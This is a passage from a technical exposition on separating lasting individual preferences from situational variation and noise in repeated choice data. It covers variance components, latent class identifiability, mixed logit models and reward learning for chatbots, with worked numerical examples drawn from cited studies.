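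Plotting each person's share of short answers exaggerates the differences between people. In world B, where everyone has the same 60% probability of choosing the short answer, 36% of people would choose it both times if given two choices, 48% would choose it once and 16% would never choose it, which looks like three distinct groups. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) gives the error of this method as on the order of 1/√t + 1/√N, for N people with t choices each. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. A better method is to find the distribution of probabilities that makes the observed counts most likely.

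### Separating the situation from noise

The 0.15 of variance within people could come from changes in their situation or from chance. To separate the two, the company can ask the same question twice on each of several occasions, with other questions in between.

Person n has probability p_no on occasion o. Two choices by the same person on the same occasion have the same p_no, so their covariance is the variance of p_no over all people and occasions. Two choices on different occasions have only the person in common. If the occasions are independent draws from that person's life, their covariance is the variance of people's average probabilities. Suppose the company finds a covariance of 0.14 within occasions and 0.09 between them.

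| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Covariance between occasions | 0.09 | 37.5% |
| Situation | 0.14 − 0.09 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Noise | 0.24 − 0.14 | 0.10 | 42% |

One population with these figures has two groups of equal size. Members of the first group pick the short answer every time on half their occasions and 80% of the time on the rest. Members of the second pick it 60% of the time on half their occasions and never on the rest. The groups still average 90% and 30%. People in this population give the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time within an occasion and 70% of the time on a different occasion.

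If the company observed only one choice per occasion, it could not separate the 0.05 from the 0.10, even after following its users for years. When choices are observed one at a time, someone whose probability switches unpredictably between 0.6 and 0 produces the same kind of record as someone with a constant probability of 0.3. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007) note in *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses* that analysts often add a parameter for extra variance to models of single yes-or-no responses, even though such responses cannot support one.

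Software may still produce a number because the analyst has assumed a particular mathematical form. A probit model, which uses the cumulative normal curve where logit uses the logistic one, shows the difficulty. Suppose the taste coefficient is 1 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If each occasion also adds an independent normal shift with the same standard deviation, raising the coefficient to √2 (about 1.41) restores exactly the same choice probabilities. In a logit model, the shift slightly changes the shape of the curve, so a program can estimate it, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption that the other errors are exactly logistic.

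Asking the same question twice is also not enough unless the data show who answered. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) constructs a table with 20 rows, each containing two answers to the same question. Eight rows have A both times and twelve have B both times. If all the answers were independent, we would expect 48% of the rows to contain one of each, but none do. The rows could be 20 sessions with one person whose preference changed between sessions, or single sessions with 20 people whose preferences differ. The table would be the same in both cases, so the company has to know which sessions belong to the same person.

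Psychologists who use this design usually describe it in terms of true preferences and errors. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks, with random errors on top. In another of Birnbaum's invented tables, 50% choose one option twice, 30% choose the other twice, and 10% switch in each direction, the same proportions as in the within-occasion data above. He fits it with a true preference for the more popular option in 63% of cases and an error rate of 11%. This population is much simpler than the one with four different probabilities. Both populations imply a noise variance of about 0.10, so the company can split the variance without deciding between them.

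### Crossing people with contexts

The 0.05 attributed to the situation still combines the context effect that all users share with the person-by-context interaction. The company has to separate the two before it can tell whether knowing the context is enough.

Educational researchers face the same problem when they grade essays, and they use *generalizability theory* to divide the variation in scores among its sources. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains it with a hypothetical study in which every person writes on every essay prompt and every rater scores every essay. This crossed design gives one variance for each factor (person, prompt and rater), one for each pair of factors, and a residual that combines the three-way interaction with all other error.

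In Brennan's invented results, the variance is 0.25 for persons, 0.06 for prompts and 0.15 for the interaction between them. Prompts therefore differ somewhat in average difficulty, but their relative difficulty varies more from person to person. The components that involve raters are small (0.02 for raters, 0.04 for their interaction with persons and zero for their interaction with prompts), and the residual is 0.12.

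In preference data, contexts take the place of prompts, and repeated askings of the same question (replicates) take the place of raters. Replicates have no systematic effect of their own, so the only sources of variation are the person, the context, their interaction and noise. The company can identify these by comparing four kinds of pairs of choices. Suppose the two contexts are work and study. In one version of the earlier population, both groups pick the short answer more often at work. The first group picks it 100% of the time at work and 80% when studying, and the second picks it 60% of the time at work and never when studying. In another version, the second group never picks it at work but picks it 60% of the time when studying.

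| Pair of choices | What the covariance contains | Groups move together | Groups move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same context | Person + context + interaction | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Same person, contexts drawn independently | Person | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Different people, same context | Context | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Different people, contexts drawn independently | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the person and context figures from 0.14 leaves an interaction of 0.01 when the groups move together and 0.04 when they move apart. The company cannot distinguish these cases from choices by one person at a time, because the first two rows are the same in both. It also needs to see different people in the same context. Contexts drawn independently sometimes repeat by chance, but Brennan's formulas assume a pool of prompts so large that this hardly ever happens.

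Estimating the interaction between person and context requires replicates. Brennan takes the variation in how particular people do on particular prompts, subtracts the residual variation and divides by the number of raters. With only one observation for each person in each context, there would be no separate estimate of the residual variation to subtract, and a user who happened to pick an unusual answer would seem to have unusual taste. If Ben answers both replicates on the same evening, when he is tired, the effect of his tiredness will be counted as part of the interaction between Ben and studying. Another pair of answers from a different evening of studying would show how much of that interaction recurs.

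The same arithmetic can help the company decide which questions to ask. Under Brennan's figures, comparisons between people have a reliability of 0.59 when six raters score one prompt, and 0.75 when there are six prompts with one rater each. If the interaction is large, a developer who wants to learn a user's average taste should therefore spread the questions over many contexts. Repeating a question in the same context mainly helps to measure noise.

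Unlike essay scores, choices can make people look more alike than they are when one answer is very popular. *Variance partitioning in multilevel logistic models that exhibit overdispersion* (Browne, Subramanian and colleagues, 2005) contrasts yes-or-no responses with continuous ones, for which dividing variance between levels is straightforward. The logistic curve flattens near zero and one, so the same difference in taste produces a smaller difference in probability there. In the first example, adding 3 to everyone's reward for the short answer moves the two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.99 and 0.90. People's tastes differ as much as before, but the intraclass correlation of their choices drops from 0.375 to about 0.05.

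The curve can also create an interaction in choice probabilities when there is none in tastes. If studying reduces everyone's reward for the short answer by 2, a user who picked it 99% of the time will pick it 93% of the time, while one who picked it 60% of the time will drop to 17%. An analyst would therefore find a large interaction in the probabilities but none in the rewards. This ambiguity disappears when a context makes some people more likely to pick the short answer and others less likely, because no increasing transformation can turn changes in opposite directions into the same shift for everyone.

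### Sorting people into types

Two choices per person identify the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities, but not the rest of the distribution. Suppose 20% of users never pick the short answer and the other 80% pick it three quarters of the time. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, the same as when half of users pick the short answer 90% of the time and half pick it 30% of the time. No amount of two-choice data could tell these populations apart. A third choice per person can, because 37.8% of people in the evenly split population pick the short answer all three times, compared with 33.8% in the other.

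Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, work out how many questions are enough in general. They assume that people belong to r unseen classes and that, within a class, answers to different questions are independent. They build on a theorem by Kruskal about three questions. For each question, make a table with one row per class, listing the probability of every answer, and let I be the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. The data then determine the size of each class and all its answer probabilities, apart from which class gets which label, if

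$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2$$

With two classes, the right-hand side is 6. A yes-or-no question adds 2 to the left-hand side if the classes answer it with different probabilities, so three such questions are enough. Two questions are never enough, as Kruskal also pointed out, because a two-way table generated by several classes can be broken down into classes in more than one way.

For larger numbers of classes, Allman and colleagues divide the questions into three groups and treat each group as a single question with many possible answers. They prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no questions are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is five questions for three or four classes and seven for five to eight. The exceptions are so rare among possible parameter values that they have measure zero.

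A model can be unidentified even when it has fewer parameters than the data have free frequencies. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no questions. It has 14 parameters, and the data have 15 free frequencies, but the set of distributions the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit equally well.

The number of questions given by Allman and colleagues applies when the questions differ. A company that repeats one question may need more repeats, because each class then has the same probability for every repeat. Four classes have seven unknowns (four probabilities and three shares), but five repeats yield only five free frequencies for the number of short answers. Allman and colleagues also assume that the analyst already knows the number of classes, which a company studying its users would not.

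The assumption of independence within a class is the most dangerous for preference data. Suppose all users have the same tastes and pick the short answer 90% of the time at work and 30% of the time when studying. The company records three choices from one session per user, and half the sessions take place at work. A latent class program will find two equal classes with these probabilities. The solution is unique, as the theorem guarantees, but the classes are kinds of session rather than kinds of user. If the company labels users by class and repeats the exercise next week, half will have changed class.

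The problem remains even with several sessions for each user if the analyst ignores session boundaries. Choices within a session will agree more often than a lasting type can explain, and the program will tend to add spurious classes to account for the extra agreement. One remedy is to use a single choice from each of at least three independently drawn sessions. Everyone in this example would then have the same probability of 60%, and the extra class would disappear. Another is to model the session as a separate level below the person.

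Allman and colleagues also study hidden Markov models, in which a person's unseen state lasts for a while and may then switch. A model with two such states is almost always identifiable from three consecutive yes-or-no choices. The order of the choices matters because, if the state is a passing mood, choices covary less the further apart they are, whereas if it is a lasting type, the first and third covary as strongly as the first and second.

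### Recovering average utility

A company that can offer only one version of its chatbot might not care about types. It might simply want the version with the highest average utility. The pooled methods discussed earlier cannot guarantee this, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility they can lose. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number β that sets how consistently people choose the option they prefer. If every user makes one comparison, then with many options no method can guarantee to come within a factor of

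$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

of the best achievable average utility. When β is 5, the factor is about 2.5.

The population used in the proof can be illustrated with β = 5. About a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out in the comparisons, so every answer wins exactly half the time against every other, and the learner can only guess which one is special.

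If each user compares the special answer with an ordinary one twice, the covariance between the user's two choices is 0.06, compared with zero when both answers are ordinary. The company can therefore tell that the special answer is contentious, but not whether it is the best or the worst. Two comparisons per user would give the same data in a mirror-image population, where a fifth of users strongly dislike the special answer and the rest slightly prefer it. Three comparisons per user would distinguish the populations, because 24% of users would pick the special answer all three times in the original and 19% would in the mirror image.

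This extra information helps only a method that tracks who made each comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that their bound still applies to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback when users make several comparisons each, because that method ignores which comparisons came from the same user.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that no fixed number of repeats is always enough to rank two language models by average utility. Aiyer and Shao define a context as one user with one task, draw many contexts at random, and collect d comparisons of the same two models in each. If model A wins with probability p in a given context, the difference in utility is (1/β) log(p/(1−p)), and the average of this difference over contexts determines which model should rank higher. But d comparisons per context reveal only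 the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. For every d, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations with the same averages but opposite rankings.

The difference in average utility that can go undetected between two such populations shrinks exponentially as d grows. To rank models whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, the best methods need a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Halving Δ therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats.

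A more obvious method does much worse. It estimates the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages the results. If the true difference is 1, chance can push the estimate below 1 but never above it, so the estimate is too low on average. This bias is of order 1/√d, and adding more contexts doesn't remove it. The number of repeats therefore has to grow at least as fast as 1/Δ².

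One of their corrections removes the limit and replaces the logarithm with harmonic numbers, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If A wins W of the d comparisons, the estimate becomes (H_W − H_{d−W})/β. When β is 1, utilities are on the log-odds scale, so if A wins with probability 0.9, the true difference is 2.20. The estimate averages 0.80 with one comparison, 1.72 with five and 2.01 with ten, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially as d grows.

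Another method stops after a random number of repeats in each context and gives later repeats more weight because fewer contexts reach them. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per context. Some contexts still need many more, and the number of contexts needed grows roughly as 1/Δ² with any of these methods.

Existing data fall well short of this design. Aiyer and Shao point out that the January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even a user with three votes probably cast them on different prompts, and each prompt counts as a new context. Repeated choices within a context also wouldn't show whether utility varies between users or between one user's tasks, since Aiyer and Shao average over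 both. To distinguish the two, the company would still have to give the same users several tasks.

### When the second answer depends on the first

All of these calculations treat repeated choices as independent after accounting for the person and the occasion. But people who remember their previous answer may repeat it. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model and note that a user's answers to the same pair could be perfectly correlated, in which case a repeat would add no information. Aiyer and Shao assume this does not happen, and their results depend on that assumption.

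When people remember an earlier answer and repeat it, noise looks like a stable preference. If half the replicates in the earlier example are copies of the first answer, the covariance within occasions rises from 0.14 to 0.19. The estimated variance from the situation then doubles to 0.10, and the estimated noise halves to 0.05. If people also remember their answers from one occasion to the next, some of the noise will appear as a difference between people.

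Fatigue has the opposite effect. If tired users answer the second replicate at random 20% of the time, the covariance within occasions drops to 0.112. An analyst who subtracts the covariance of 0.09 between fresh answers on different occasions will attribute only 0.02 to the situation, less than half the true figure.

Experimenters can reduce these problems by placing the two presentations among many similar choices and varying their order, as Birnbaum and Wan (2020) recommend in *MARTER*. They call repeats within a brief session "replications" and repeats across sessions "repetitions", because people may have learned something between sessions. State dependence, in which a past choice changes a person's later preferences, breaks the independence assumption in the same way.

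Some violations can be detected in the data. If switches between replicates are random errors, as many people should switch from A to B as from B to A. In one of Birnbaum's invented tables, 25 people in 100 switch one way and only 5 the other, which is far too uneven to be chance. This test can detect learning that shifts everyone's choices in the same direction, but not memory, which reduces switches in both directions equally. Varying the number of questions between replicates would be more informative, since agreement due to memory should decrease as the number increases.

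Studies of choices between gambles, Birnbaum's field, provide evidence against the assumption that occasions are independent draws. He describes experiments with Bahra in which some participants reversed all 20 of their choices from one block of trials to another, which would be extremely unlikely if each choice were an independent draw. Birnbaum and Wan report that people reverse fewer preferences between blocks close together in time than between blocks further apart. Cha and colleagues have disputed the tests behind some of these findings and argued that the violations of independence do not replicate, which Birnbaum denies.

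If moods last from one session to the next, an analyst using a short study will mistake them for lasting tastes. Suppose half of the 0.05 from the situation carries over to the following session. The covariance between sessions is 0.115, so the analyst will attribute 0.115 to the person and only 0.025 to the situation. With sessions at several different intervals, the analyst can measure how the covariance falls as the gap grows. The level at which it stops falling is a better estimate of between-person heterogeneity, at least over the length of the study.

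## Choice surveys and simulations that estimate both kinds of variation

In a stated-choice survey, respondents choose between a few hypothetical options several times, with new descriptions each time. *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) uses a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each respondent answered six questions, and each question offered two vaccines, both available either free or for a fee, or no vaccine. Nine attributes described the options, including the remaining risk of infection, the risk of side effects, the waiting time and the fee. The British part of the survey has 12,882 choices by 2,147 people.

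Surveys like this produce panel data, and most analysts hold each respondent's tastes fixed across questions, following a 1998 paper by Revelt and Train on household appliances. In *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020) connect this practice to Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are stable. They point out that if people construct preferences as they choose, as Bettman and colleagues argued, models should also let each person's tastes vary from one question to the next.

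### Adding a second level

The usual mixed logit draws one vector of tastes β_n for each person. The two-level version treats β_n as that person's average and draws a new vector around it for every question:

$$\beta_n \sim N(\mu, \Sigma_B), \qquad \beta_{nt} \sim N(\beta_n, \Sigma_W)$$

Here μ is the population mean. The covariance matrix Σ_B holds the variance of each taste across people and the covariances between tastes. Σ_W holds the same quantities for changes within a person from one question to the next.

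In the earlier five-term breakdown of a taste, Σ_B describes the person term. Σ_W combines the shared effect of a situation, its interaction with the person, and whatever is peculiar to the occasion. The model has no input for the situation, so it treats all three as random draws that are independent across questions.

The likelihood puts a choice-level mixture inside a person-level one:

$$\prod_n \int \Big[ \prod_t \int L(y_{nt}\mid \beta_{nt})\, f(\beta_{nt}\mid \beta_n, \Sigma_W)\, d\beta_{nt} \Big]\, f(\beta_n \mid \mu, \Sigma_B)\, d\beta_n$$

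where f is the normal density. The inner integral averages over the tastes a person might have on one question, and the outer integral averages over people.

Each question is a separate occasion, so these surveys usually have no replicates to separate Σ_W from ordinary choice noise. They can instead compare questions with small and large differences between the options. Suppose a respondent's taste for saving money averages 1 per franc, with a standard deviation of 1 from question to question, and the remaining noise is normal, also with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical options 76% of the time when it saves one franc, 81% when it saves two and 83% when it saves four. The figure never passes 84%, because her taste for saving is negative on 16% of occasions. If her taste were constant and she still picked the cheaper option 76% of the time for one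 franc, she would pick it 92% of the time for two and almost always for four.

So an analyst can estimate Σ_W from how inconsistent people remain when the options are far apart. This evidence is indirect, because consistency would level off at the same point for a respondent with a constant taste who overlooked the price in about a third of the questions.

### Fitting the model

Neither integral has an exact solution, so maximum simulated likelihood replaces both with averages over random draws and searches for the values of μ, Σ_B and Σ_W that make the observed choices most probable. With 200 draws at each level, 1,000 people and eight questions each, the program computes 320 million choice probabilities every time it evaluates the likelihood.

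Bayesian sampling avoids the nested averages by treating every person's and every occasion's tastes as unknowns and updating them in turn. *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity* (Becker, Danaf and colleagues, 2018) uses five steps. The program draws the population mean given everyone's current average tastes, then Σ_B, then Σ_W. It then draws each person's average from a distribution centred between the population mean and the mean of that person's occasion tastes. Last, it proposes a small change to the tastes on each occasion and accepts or rejects it, depending partly on how well the new tastes explain the choice. It repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times. Only the last step uses the choices directly, and it has just one choice from which to estimate each occasion's tastes.

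Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions for the unknowns and adjusts it to match the true posterior distribution as closely as possible. To keep the problem manageable, the family usually treats blocks of unknowns as independent, which can distort the estimated split between the two kinds of variation. In a conference version of their paper, Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found the method noticeably less accurate than sampling and attributed this to the independence assumption. For the 2020 version, they wrote each occasion's taste as the person's average plus a separate deviation. This leaves the model unchanged, but without it the method severely underestimated Σ_B.

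### Recovering known variances

In a simulation, researchers choose the variances, generate artificial choices and check whether a program recovers those variances. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, did this for 31 forms of heterogeneity in more than 16,000 estimation runs. When tastes differed only between people, every method they tried captured the variation if the sample was large enough. When tastes also varied within people, only the most computationally intensive method captured both sources adequately. They also found taste variation hard to recover from cross-sectional data, which contain one choice per person, and concluded that these models may need more data than analysts usually assume.

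Becker and colleagues give detailed figures for one case. Each simulated buyer made eight choices among three cars, with the option of rejecting all three. Tastes for large cars and for electric cars varied between buyers and, in some versions of the data, also within the same buyer. The researchers fitted the two-level model to 2,000 buyers and again to 4,000.

| True within-person standard deviation | Estimate with 2,000 people | Estimate with 4,000 people |
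|---|---|---|
| Large car: 0 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Large car: 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Large car: 2 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Electric car: 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Electric car: 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Electric car: 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The model estimates large within-person variation well and small variation poorly. It also gives a positive estimate when there is none. With 4,000 people, that estimate is 0.26, more than four times its standard error, so an analyst who relied on the ratio would wrongly report within-person variation. The ratio is a bad test because a standard deviation cannot go below zero. Comparing the fit of the two models gave the right answer in every version of the data. In one of the difficult cases, the sampler had still not converged after a million cycles.

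Becker and colleagues also fitted the one-level model to data with strong within-person variation, to see where the missing variation would go.

| 2,000 people, strong within-person variation | True value | One-level model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean taste for a large car | 2.49 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| Between-person SD, large car | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Between-person SD, electric car | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
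| Typical size of the choice noise | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Most of the variation between questions went into choice noise, which the one-level model overestimated by more than 40%. Becker and colleagues stress that some was also counted as differences between people, since the spread of tastes for electric cars grew by about 20% relative to the mean. For large cars the change was only 1%, so the evidence for this second error is mixed. The simulation is also a mild test because it draws a new deviation for every question. Deviations that lasted for several questions would be more likely to be counted as lasting tastes in the one-level model.

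Krueger and colleagues compared the three fitting methods on artificial data in which two thirds of the variance in tastes was between people and one third was within them. With 250 people and eight choices each, Bayesian sampling had a typical error of 0.11 in the entries of Σ_B and 0.19 in those of Σ_W, although the variances in Σ_W were only half as large. With 1,000 people and 16 choices each, the errors fell to 0.04 and 0.08.

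The variational method estimated Σ_W more accurately than sampling in most settings, and took 14 minutes on the larger dataset compared with more than three hours for sampling. But its error in Σ_W hardly changed with more data. When tastes were strongly correlated, its error stayed at about 0.11 from the smallest dataset to the largest, while sampling's error fell from 0.21 to 0.08. The variational method's error therefore looks like a bias that larger samples will not remove.

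### Estimates from real choices

*Allowing for intra-respondent variations in coefficients estimated on repeated choice data* (Hess and Rose, 2009) found that the two-level model performed better than the usual one in a survey about travel routes. According to Becker and colleagues, one reason Hess and Rose give for changing tastes is that people tend to consider only some of the attributes while they are still learning how the survey works. If so, Σ_W in a survey partly measures how people deal with surveys.

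Preferences in choice survey data still seem to vary mostly between people. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (Łukawska, Jensen and Rodrigues, 2022) cites a survey on wetland conservation in Belarus, published by Hess and Giergiczny in 2015, in which most of the heterogeneity was between respondents. Allowing for variation within respondents as well improved the fit further.

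Becker and colleagues found a different balance in a travel diary based on a week of location records from 357 people in Basel, who made 10,202 trips by car, public transport, bicycle or on foot. They modelled the logarithm of how much people would pay to save travel time. Its standard deviation was 0.816 between people and 0.821 within them, so each accounted for about half of the variance. A person one standard deviation above the mean values time about 2.3 times as much as the typical person does. On an occasion one standard deviation above their own average, a person values time about 2.3 times as much as they usually do.

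Adding the second level barely changed the between-person figure, which had been 0.809. The estimated choice noise fell by 23%, so most of the variation estimated as within-person in the two-level model had been estimated as noise in the one-level model, as in the simulation. Becker and colleagues report a median value of time of 8.11 francs an hour with one level and 13.87 with two, although their coefficients alone imply a rise of only about a third.

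Circumstances change more over a week of travel than during one sitting with a questionnaire, which probably explains much of the contrast with the wetland survey. Becker and colleagues note that travel diaries record little about each trip and often omit how many people travelled together. A parent who walks to work alone and drives three children to a swimming lesson will therefore seem to have erratic tastes. The half of the variation that lies within people largely measures how much the diary left out. Things that were true only that week, such as a broken bicycle, may be included in the half between people.

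### Noisy choosers and weak tastes

Logit coefficients measure tastes relative to choice noise. Suppose two people value an hour of travel time at 10 francs, but one answers carefully and the other in a hurry. The careful person might have coefficients of −0.2 per franc and −2 per hour, and the hurried one −0.1 and −1. Offered a train that is an hour faster than the bus and costs 5 francs more, the careful person takes the train 73% of the time and the hurried one 62%. An analyst who assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy will conclude that their tastes differ.

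Economists call this *scale heterogeneity*, meaning differences in how noisily people choose. The hurried person's coefficients are all smaller by the same factor, so the ratio between them, the 10 francs an hour, is unchanged. A mixed logit that lets tastes be correlated can reproduce this pattern, which then appears in the estimates as a difference in tastes. But someone who answers carefully and cares half as much about both time and money would produce the same pattern of choices. Observing more choices would not distinguish the two explanations, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio of taste to noise.

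The confusion can also arise within a person. If respondents tire towards the end of a survey, all their coefficients shrink together in the last few questions, and this shrinkage will appear in the two-level model's Σ_W as a change in tastes. If Σ_W shows all the tastes rising and falling together in proportion to their averages, that is a reason to suspect fatigue.

Expressing every taste in money is a partial remedy. Becker and colleagues did this in their car simulation by fixing the price coefficient at −1 and giving each person a separate noise parameter. The hurried and the careful traveller would then have the same taste, 10 francs an hour, and differ only in noise. The noise parameter is still ambiguous because it is large both for people who choose carelessly and for people who don't much mind which option they get.

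The ambiguity does little harm in a system that serves one person at a time, since both explanations give the same ranking of the options. It matters when someone adds up rewards across people, because treating the hurried traveller as a person with weak preferences halves the weight of that traveller's wishes.

### Letting recorded context shift tastes

Σ_W measures how much a person's tastes move without saying when they will move. Łukawska and colleagues replace part of that random movement with a prediction. In their context-aware mixed logit, the tastes of person n on occasion t are

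$$\beta_{nt} = \beta_n + h(c_t)$$

where c_t is the recorded context, for instance the weather, and h is a small neural network that converts it into a shift in each taste. The program fits the network and the distribution of β_n together.

The shift is the same for everybody, so the model includes the person term and the shared context term but not the interaction. For Ana, who always wants short answers, and Ben, who wants long ones only when studying, a model with the right averages would put Ana's taste for length at −3 at work and −1 when studying, and Ben's at −1 and +1. All four estimates have the right direction but the wrong strength. Łukawska and colleagues suggest that if a common shift is too strong an assumption, the network could also take personal characteristics such as age as inputs. It would then learn different shifts for different kinds of people, but two people with the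 same characteristics would still get the same shift.

In a simulation, artificial travellers chose among nine routes, and two yes-or-no features of the context raised their taste for one attribute from 2 to 3, 4 or 5. With 500 travellers and 50 trips each, the context-aware model estimated a base of 2.02 and shifts of 1.05, 2.01 and 3.04. An ordinary mixed logit without the context again treated its effects as noise, and estimated all the other tastes too close to zero. It put one taste with a true value of −10 at −6.3, while the context-aware model put it at −10.1.

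The models estimated differences between people less well. The true standard deviation of the shifted taste across travellers was 0.2, but all three models estimated it at about 2, with so much uncertainty that none of the estimates differed significantly from zero. The simulation supports using the method to estimate shared effects of context, but not to separate those effects from differences between people.

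Their third model was a mixed logit with hand-written terms for each combination of contexts. When both features were yes-or-no, it predicted new trips about as well as the neural network. In a second simulation, where one feature was continuous, the network recovered the shifts more accurately, with an error of 0.13 against 0.63. But the researchers gave the hand-written model only a yes-or-no version of that feature, so we can't tell much from this comparison about how well a more careful hand-written model would do. The network's main advantage is that researchers don't have to write out the combinations in advance.

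Łukawska and colleagues also applied the model to 119,448 bicycle trips by 8,555 people in the Copenhagen area, with three recorded features of the context. Cyclists decide whether to ride in the rain, just as chatbot users choose their own prompts. Because the records identify the cyclist, the person term can account for lasting differences between hardy and cautious riders, but it cannot correct for a rider who goes out in the rain only when the trip is urgent.

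### Better fit and better forecasts

An estimate of heterogeneity may describe a population accurately without helping to predict choices. Hess and van Cranenburgh examined this using the vaccine survey and location records of 11,346 trips by 400 people in a British travel study. They fitted seven models to each dataset. Some gave everyone the same tastes, and others let tastes vary between people through continuous mixtures or latent classes. For testing, they set aside all the choices of a fifth of the people and the last choice of everyone else.

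The mixtures fitted the estimation data far better than the simple models did. In the travel data, eight extra parameters raised the log-likelihood from −3,789 to −2,605. But when Hess and van Cranenburgh tested the models on new people, the simple models assigned a higher average probability to the options those people chose in both datasets.

A person-level mixture gains its advantage in likelihood by accounting for the similarity among one person's choices. To predict a single choice by someone who isn't in the data, the model has to average over the whole distribution of tastes, so it gives the same prediction for everyone who faces the same options. Hess and van Cranenburgh also tried mixtures that ignored which choices came from the same person. The estimation ran into numerical problems, and these mixtures barely improved on the models without random variation in tastes, because almost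 all the information about heterogeneity came from knowing who had made each choice.

The mixtures did much better when predictions used a person's own earlier choices, and they then predicted people's last choices substantially better than the simple models did in both datasets. This held for the vaccine survey even though its last question had quite different fees and waiting times from the others. In a latent class model, the probability that a person belongs to a class is found by multiplying the class's share by the probability that someone in it would have made the person's earlier choices, then rescaling the results for all classes to add up to one. With the two equally common types described earlier, who pick the long answer 90% and 10% of the time, three long answers in a row raise the forecast for the next one from 50% to 90%.

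The comparison for new people calls for some caution because it uses the average probability of the chosen option, which favors overconfident models. If people take the bus 60% of the time, a model that gives the correct probabilities scores 0.52, while one that is certain of the bus every time scores 0.60. Measuring the models' errors in predicting each option's overall share avoids this problem, and the results are less uniform. On new people in the vaccine survey, the models without random tastes had the largest errors. These results therefore don't establish that mixtures bring no benefit for new people, but the gain in fit clearly overstates the benefit.

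The second level improves forecasts even less for people already in the sample. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, adding it to a one-level mixture reduced the error in predicted probabilities for new people by 5% to 44%, mostly because the model then had the right overall spread of tastes. For people already in the sample, it changed the error by about 1% at most. In the car simulation by Becker and colleagues, the average probability of the chosen option rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.540. According to Łukawska and colleagues, a later paper by Krueger and others (2021) also found only a minor improvement.

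Krueger and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the model pulling its estimates of individual tastes towards the population mean, even after 16 choices. A simpler reason is that the model also assumes each deviation is a new draw, so knowing that Ben's tastes vary a lot makes the forecast less certain but does not indicate which way he will lean next time. In the Basel data, the average probability of the chosen mode of transport rose from 0.50 to 0.60 when Becker and colleagues used tastes inferred for each trip, but they inferred those tastes partly from the choice being predicted, so nobody could have made that forecast beforehand.

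A reward learner can use differences between people when it recognises a returning user and has some of that user's earlier choices. For a first-time user, it can use the distribution of tastes but cannot place the user within it. Hess and van Cranenburgh advise people forecasting for individuals whose earlier choices they lack to work on the recorded inputs instead. In their data, adding sex, age and income to the models usually improved predictions a little. Variation within a person improves forecasts only if the system can observe something that changes with it, as the context-aware model requires. If most people's preferences shift in the same way, that observation can improve forecasts for new users as well as returning ones.

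## Experiments and observational studies that return to the same people

In a laboratory, researchers can set the options exactly, pay people according to their choices and invite them back to answer the same questions again. Many of these experiments use lotteries, because two well-developed theories make different predictions about them. Under expected utility theory, a person gives each prize a utility, multiplies it by the prize's probability and picks the lottery with the higher total. Under prospect theory, people judge prizes as gains or losses from a reference point, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Models that mix the two theories raise the question of whether each person follows one theory throughout or follows different theories in different choices.

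### One theory per choice

Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, gave 158 people at the University of Central Florida 60 pairs of lotteries each and paid them for three. One group could win between $0 and $15. Another group started with $15 and faced losses that led to the same final amounts. The third group started with $8 and faced both gains and losses.

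The fitted model was a choice-level mixture, in which expected utility theory explains any given choice with probability π and prospect theory explains it otherwise. The estimate of π was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.69, so the data supported the two theories about equally.

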